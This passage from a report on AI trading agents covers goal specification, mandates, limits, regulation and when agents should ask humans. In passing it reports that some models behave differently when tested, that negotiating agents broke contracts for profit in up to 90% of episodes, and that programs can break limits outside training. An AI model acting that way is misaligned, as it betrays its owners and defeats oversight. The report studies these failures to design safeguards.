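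His argument is too pessimistic about current language-model agents. Researchers have found many of the agents' failures by changing a headline or a sentence of the instructions and watching what they did. But such tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks of, and Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently when being tested. Brunnermeier's human fallback doesn't depend on understanding the agents, but it would be expensive because a market that traders use only in emergencies may have few buyers and sellers during one.

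### Which measures are binding

Most of the new measures are proposals, or would affect trading agents only indirectly.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US order checks under the Market Access Rule | Binding on brokers |
| Platforms' terms for customers' agents | Binding as contracts, within the limits of securities law |
| British firms' reports on important technology suppliers | Binding from 18 March 2027 |
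| British guidance on cyber risk | Consultation opened on 19 November 2026 |
| British payment rules for AI agents | Government consultation planned as of June 2026 |
| Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for adopting AI | Guidance without the force of law |
| Public policy aims in agents' objectives, market-wide kill switches | Ideas for research |
| Separate markets with a human fallback | Academic proposal |

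The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from different countries, opened a consultation on 10 June 2026 on its proposed practices for firms, including management oversight, testing and incident handling. National regulators would have to turn these practices into rules before they could penalise a firm for ignoring them.

British regulators will learn from the reporting requirement which firms depend on the same outside suppliers. The reports could show that many banks rely on one AI company, but not how the banks' agents will trade. They would also leave out retail investors who connect an agent themselves.

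In the United States, an agent's orders go through the same checks as any other customer's, and nobody has to record what the agent is supposed to achieve. A customer can therefore give an agent real money and a one-line goal that nobody examines closely until a support worker handles a complaint.

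## Ways to specify and bound a trading agent's goal

An owner who gives an agent money and a one-line goal has not said what it should do in most of the situations it could face. Contracts between people have the same problem. Economists and lawyers have studied it for decades, and computer scientists have applied their work to AI. Brokers and payment companies have also developed practical ways to record what a customer wants.

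### Why no instruction covers every case

Suppose a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The contract doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every case, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't observe.

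*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI program's stated objective to a contract. Designers leave terms out of the objective for reasons similar to those of people who write contracts: they didn't think of a case, decided it wasn't worth the effort, or couldn't express it in a form the program could learn. The paper concludes that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

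Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. If a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that others would blame her for breaking one. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries across knocks the vase over. The selling program of May 2010 was like the robot, since it had only its 9% rule and no way to take into account that a client might object to a 5% fall.

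Adding one precise term to an objective can also make an agent do worse on the rest of it. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't measure. A trading agent scored on its average selling price could likewise hold on to the shares that are hardest to sell, because selling them would lower the average.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about law and custom, so they might fill gaps as the worker does. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, argues that courts should learn to use them to fill gaps in people's contracts. But an agent might not use such knowledge when it makes its own agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out while prices changed and food spoiled. In one very unpredictable setting,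 only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The agents didn't add clauses for contingencies unless the prompt told them to.

The agents also broke their contracts for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes, depending on the setup. Instructions or incentives against this reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. An owner who adds the missing term therefore can't assume the agent will obey it.

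### Treating the instruction as evidence

An agent could allow for gaps by treating its stated objective as a clue to what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write objectives that work well in the conditions they have in mind:

chance of writing an objective ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those conditions)

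The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. The agent applies this formula in reverse, using the objective it received to estimate which true goals are likely.

In the main experiment, a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. An objective with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the stated objective is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. The robot then judges each route by its worst result under any of the likely goals, and chooses the route where that result is best. It entered lava less often than a robot that took its objective literally. The method worked less well when software first classified the terrain, because the true goal was harder to infer from the classifications than from the raw observations.

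The same reasoning applies to a program told to sell a fixed share of trading volume. On calm days, this rule would satisfy both an owner who cares about price and one who cares only about finishing the sale. Suppose the two goals are equally likely and the price has just fallen 5%. The values below are invented.

| Action | Value if only finishing matters | Value if price matters too | Average | Worst case |
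|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep selling | 10 | −8 | 1 | −8 |
| Pause | −2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A program that maximises the average result across its possible goals keeps selling, while one that guards against the worst case pauses. Pausing is a mistake if the owner only wanted to finish selling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback: a robot that avoids unexpected lava will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Guarding against the worst case also fails if the list of possible goals omits the true one. The researchers expected that asking the designer questions would be an important part of the solution.

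Since 2025, researchers have extended both ideas. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract comparison to language models. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a version of the user's intent with some information lost, such as which options the user silently rejected. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses uncertainty as a sign that a stated reward may be wrong, but doesn't try to infer the true one.

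*AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without telling it what the person wanted. This is an assistance game, in which both players share a goal that only the person knows at first. Unlike a half-finished Minecraft house, market prices keep changing while a trading agent works out what the person wants.

### Limits and penalties

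A safer way to state a trading goal is to separate what the agent should maximise from what it must never do. For a seller, this could be:

maximise E[*V*], subject to

- price ≥ lowest allowed price
- quantity sold ≤ largest allowed quantity
- loss ≤ largest allowed loss
- time ≤ deadline

*V* is the value of the result to the owner, and E[*V*] is its expected value. The alternative to enforcing the limits is to subtract a penalty from *V* when the agent exceeds them.

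Suppose an owner wants an agent to hold no more than $1 million of one company's shares, although its broker would allow $5 million. The agent's objective is its expected profit minus 2 cents for every dollar it holds above $1 million.

| Expected return | Profit on $1 million | Profit on $5 million | Penalty on $5 million | Net result on $5 million | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | −$30,000 | $1 million |
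| 3% | $30,000 | $150,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 | $5 million |

With a penalty of 2 cents for each dollar above the $1 million limit, the agent exceeds the limit whenever it expects a return above 2%. Raising the penalty to 5 cents would only raise that threshold to 5%. The expected return is the agent's own estimate, which can be wrong. If a faulty price feed makes the share look 10% too cheap, the agent buys the full $5 million when the owner most needs the limit to hold. Software at the broker that rejects any order taking the position above $1 million doesn't depend on that estimate.

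Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise a common form of penalty in machine learning that applies to the whole quantity instead of only the excess over a limit. If the agent paid 2 cents for every dollar it held, it would hold nothing at an expected return of 1% and $5 million at 3%. They also give a problem that no fixed penalty of this kind can solve, which is to minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5. The answer is *x* = π/6. If the program minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x* instead, it chooses π/2 when *c* is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 when *c* is above 1, which is much stricter than necessary. When *c* is exactly 1, it can choose either of these values, but not π/6.

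Anyone can check a stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning. Penalties still suit real preferences. The risk term in Almgren and Chriss's formula is a suitable penalty because sellers do accept more risk for a lower expected cost.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the weight on a limit during training until the program respects it. But they acknowledge that a program can respect a limit when run on its training data and break it on new data. This is a strong reason to also enforce the limit outside the program when an agent has real money. *Agent Contracts* (2026) does this for computing resources by automatically ending an agent's run if it exceeds its budget.

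*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for limits. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable program with almost any fixed goal based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Making the goal safe would require an impractical amount of information from its designer. Limiting the program's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

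The proof assumes a program that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan in it, which no current trading agent can do. But a weaker form of the argument applies to an ordinary position limit, which caps the damage from a wrong goal even if no one has found the error.

### Best execution and orders that leave room for judgement

American brokers already work under a deliberately open-ended instruction, a version of which has existed since 1968. FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for an order, so that the customer gets the most favourable price possible in current conditions. Whether a broker was diligent depends on factors such as the security's liquidity, the size of the trade, the number of markets checked and the customer's terms.

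Brokers that don't review every order must compare their results with those of competing markets at least once a quarter. They must consider factors including speed, costs, the chance that limit orders will trade, and the customer's needs. The rule doesn't rank these factors, so someone has to judge the result in context. In effect, the rule adds an implied term to every customer order.

Customers can also choose how much judgement to leave to a broker. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS*, a broker must normally try to execute a "held" order immediately, while a "not held" order lets the broker decide the price and timing. In 2010, the fund company could have given a human broker a not held order and relied on the broker to slow down when buyers disappeared.

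Customers may not realise they have given their broker discretion over the timing and price of a trade. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) describes firms whose account agreements treat some or all of a customer's orders as "not held", meaning the broker has this discretion, even for small investors who expect an immediate trade. FINRA asked for comments by 25 September on whether to update its guidance on best execution, including for parent and child orders and for brokers that use AI to handle orders.

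The duty of best execution concerns how a broker carries out an order, and usually not whether the order was wise. If a customer's agent orders the broker to sell 500 shares instead of 50, the broker can get an excellent price for all 500 and meet that duty. To hold the agent's own decisions to a similar standard, someone would have to define diligence for an agent and review what it did.

### What a payment mandate contains

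In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for agents that buy things. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first repeats back what it thinks it should buy. If the user agrees, they sign an "open" mandate, a digital document that lists the conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds a purchase that meets those conditions, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact transaction.

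Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant and the company that provides the payment details must check these mandates with deterministic code. The conditions are therefore limits enforced outside the language model. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes this sample of an open mandate:

| Field | Entry | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | $0 to $200 | Whether the user would prefer to spend less |
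| Allowed payees | One shop | What to do if the shop has nothing suitable |
| Reference | Link to a separate mandate for the purchase | Why the user wants the item |
| Agent's key | Only one agent may use the mandate | Whether that agent has the information it needs |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | Whether to buy at once or wait for a better price |

In the sample, the agent spends $199 after 13 seconds. The purchase is within the limits, but the mandate doesn't show whether the agent looked for a lower price.

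Other fields can set a total budget, a range of dates, a number of repeat payments and the allowed cards or accounts. A trading mandate would also need to specify which market a price should come from and what the user already owns, and none of the payment fields does either. Developers can add new conditions to AP2 if they define exactly how to check them.

Even a machine-readable field can be ambiguous. AP2 defines the amount range's maximum as a whole number of cents, and the sample mandate writes $200 as 20,000. But another example for the same field gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. Strict software would reject 100.50 because it isn't a whole number, while software that accepts decimals might read it as cents, or about one dollar.

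### A hedge order written out in full

Suppose a trader tells an agent, "Sell $58 million of these shares to hedge us today." The amounts in this example come from Citigroup's trading error of May 2022, but the limits are invented. "These shares" means 349 European stocks in the proportions of an index, and each unit of the index is worth about $7,655. "Hedge us" means offsetting part of a $1.075 billion bet on rising share prices.

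A competent person new to the order would still have to ask about the price, the pace and what to do with any shares left over. The mandate records the answers, and the broker's software enforces them.

| Field | Entry | Incident that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 58,000,000 US dollars, which must match a second entry of 7,580 index units to within 1% | Citigroup's trader typed a dollar amount into a field for index units |
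| Price reference | Mid-price on each share's main exchange, with no trading if the data are more than five seconds old | Binance valued collateral at prices from its own market in 2025, when the tokens were worth far more elsewhere |
| Price limit | No sale more than 2% below the share's reference price at the start | Sales without a limit took ether to ten cents in 2017 |
| Share of volume | At most 5% of recent trading in each share, and at most $250,000 a minute in total | The selling program of May 2010 sped up as volume rose and bids disappeared |
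| Stopping condition | $58 million of completed sales by the broker's count, or the close of each exchange | Knight's router lost count of its completed trades |
| Holdings before | The sale must be smaller than the exposure it is meant to offset | Nobody compared Citigroup's $444 billion basket with the bank's exposure |
| Holdings after | The change in holdings must equal the completed sales, or the agent halts | Lobstar Wilde mistook its whole balance for the tokens it had just bought |
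| Authority to halt | The trader or the risk desk can halt the agent, but only the risk desk can restart it | A Goldman employee repeatedly lifted automatic blocks |

If the agent starts at 9 a.m. and the exchanges close at 4:30 p.m., it needs to sell about $129,000 a minute. The cap of $250,000 a minute lets it catch up after a slow period, but the sale takes at least 3 hours and 52 minutes, however much volume rises. The average order is for about $166,000 of one stock. With the agent limited to 5% of volume, at least $3.3 million of that stock has to trade during the sale, so the agent may not finish selling its shares in some of the smaller companies.

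If the trader makes Citigroup's mistake and enters 58 million index units, the software rejects the order because the dollar and unit entries don't match. If both entries were wrong but matched, the check of holdings would catch the error, since a $444 billion order is more than 400 times the exposure.

A falling market is harder to handle. Suppose every share reaches its 2% limit at 11 a.m., with $29 million still to sell. If prices then fall by another 4% of their starting level, the unsold part of the hedge costs the desk about $1.16 million. If prices return to where they started, the desk is $580,000 better off than if it had sold at the limit.

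The agent can't tell which will happen, and the original instruction doesn't settle what it should do. "Hedge us today" suggests that finishing matters more than price, but the trader surely had some price in mind at which to stop. The mandate needs one more entry to rank finishing against price, such as an instruction to halt at 2% and ask the trader whether to widen the limit or hedge the rest with futures. A halt should cancel waiting orders without selling anything, because in simulations, stop-loss sales turned falls into collapses.

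Even this mandate doesn't cover every case, such as a company receiving a takeover bid at noon or a client canceling the trade that made the hedge necessary. In these cases too, the agent could halt and ask by default.

### Tighter limits, broader goals or more questions

Tight limits are the most reliable of these measures because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. Their main drawback is missed trades, as in the unfinished hedge. A mandate can be much stricter than a firm-wide block like Citigroup's because its limits apply to a single order. But someone has to fill in eight or nine fields every time, and traders in a hurry will probably rely on default values, which can go out of date.

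The limits an owner sets on a trading agent mainly protect the owner. Breeden's proposal to build public policy aims into agents' objectives would go further, but such aims are vague. The "reasonable diligence" standard for brokers is vague too, yet regulators have spent decades explaining it and reviewing how brokers apply it. Trading agents have no comparable guidance on what counts as adding to market stress.

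Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's values into an AI system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. In their example of a robot carrying boxes past a vase, a rule to disturb as little as possible fails if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment and nobody cares about the vase. Similarly, an agent that never sells in a falling market could leave a pension fund exposed to heavy losses. They want AI systems to be able to consult outside rules and institutions, as people do. To protect market stability, an exchange or regulator could set a numerical rule, for instance one that lowers an agent's maximum share of trading volume when bids become scarce. Such a rule would be easier to check than a general aim, but it would cover only one way of causing harm.

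Agents that ask when unsure need fewer rules in advance, but their questions take up people's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds on assistance games and has the agent weigh the value of an answer against the cost of getting it. Suppose an agent sees a 10% chance that its guess about a price limit is wrong, and a wrong guess would cost $500,000. An answer is worth up to $50,000, so the agent should ask if a ten-minute wait costs $20,000. If the chance of error is only 2%, the answer is worth at most $10,000 and the agent should carry on without asking. An overconfident agent will underestimate its chance of error and ask too rarely.

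One person may also have to answer several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can search old records for a missing detail, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that earlier orders contain the missing price limit, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

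Their method accounts for how the agents' questions delay one another. In simulations with three or four tasks, it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They also found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. For example, the hedging agent could sell the most liquid shares within its limits while it waits for an answer about the others.

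Wang and colleagues assume that people's answers are always correct and that each period of delay costs the same. Neither assumption is safe in a market panic. The steepest part of the May 2010 fall lasted about four minutes, so a program that kept selling while it waited for an answer could have done most of its damage before anyone replied. People also answer carelessly when they get too many questions, as happened with Citigroup's 711 warnings.

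The best time to ask about the goal is therefore before the first trade, when the trader can consider a question like "At any price?" without watching the market fall. Once trading has started, the agent should halt before it asks, although halting leaves the hedge unfinished until someone answers.
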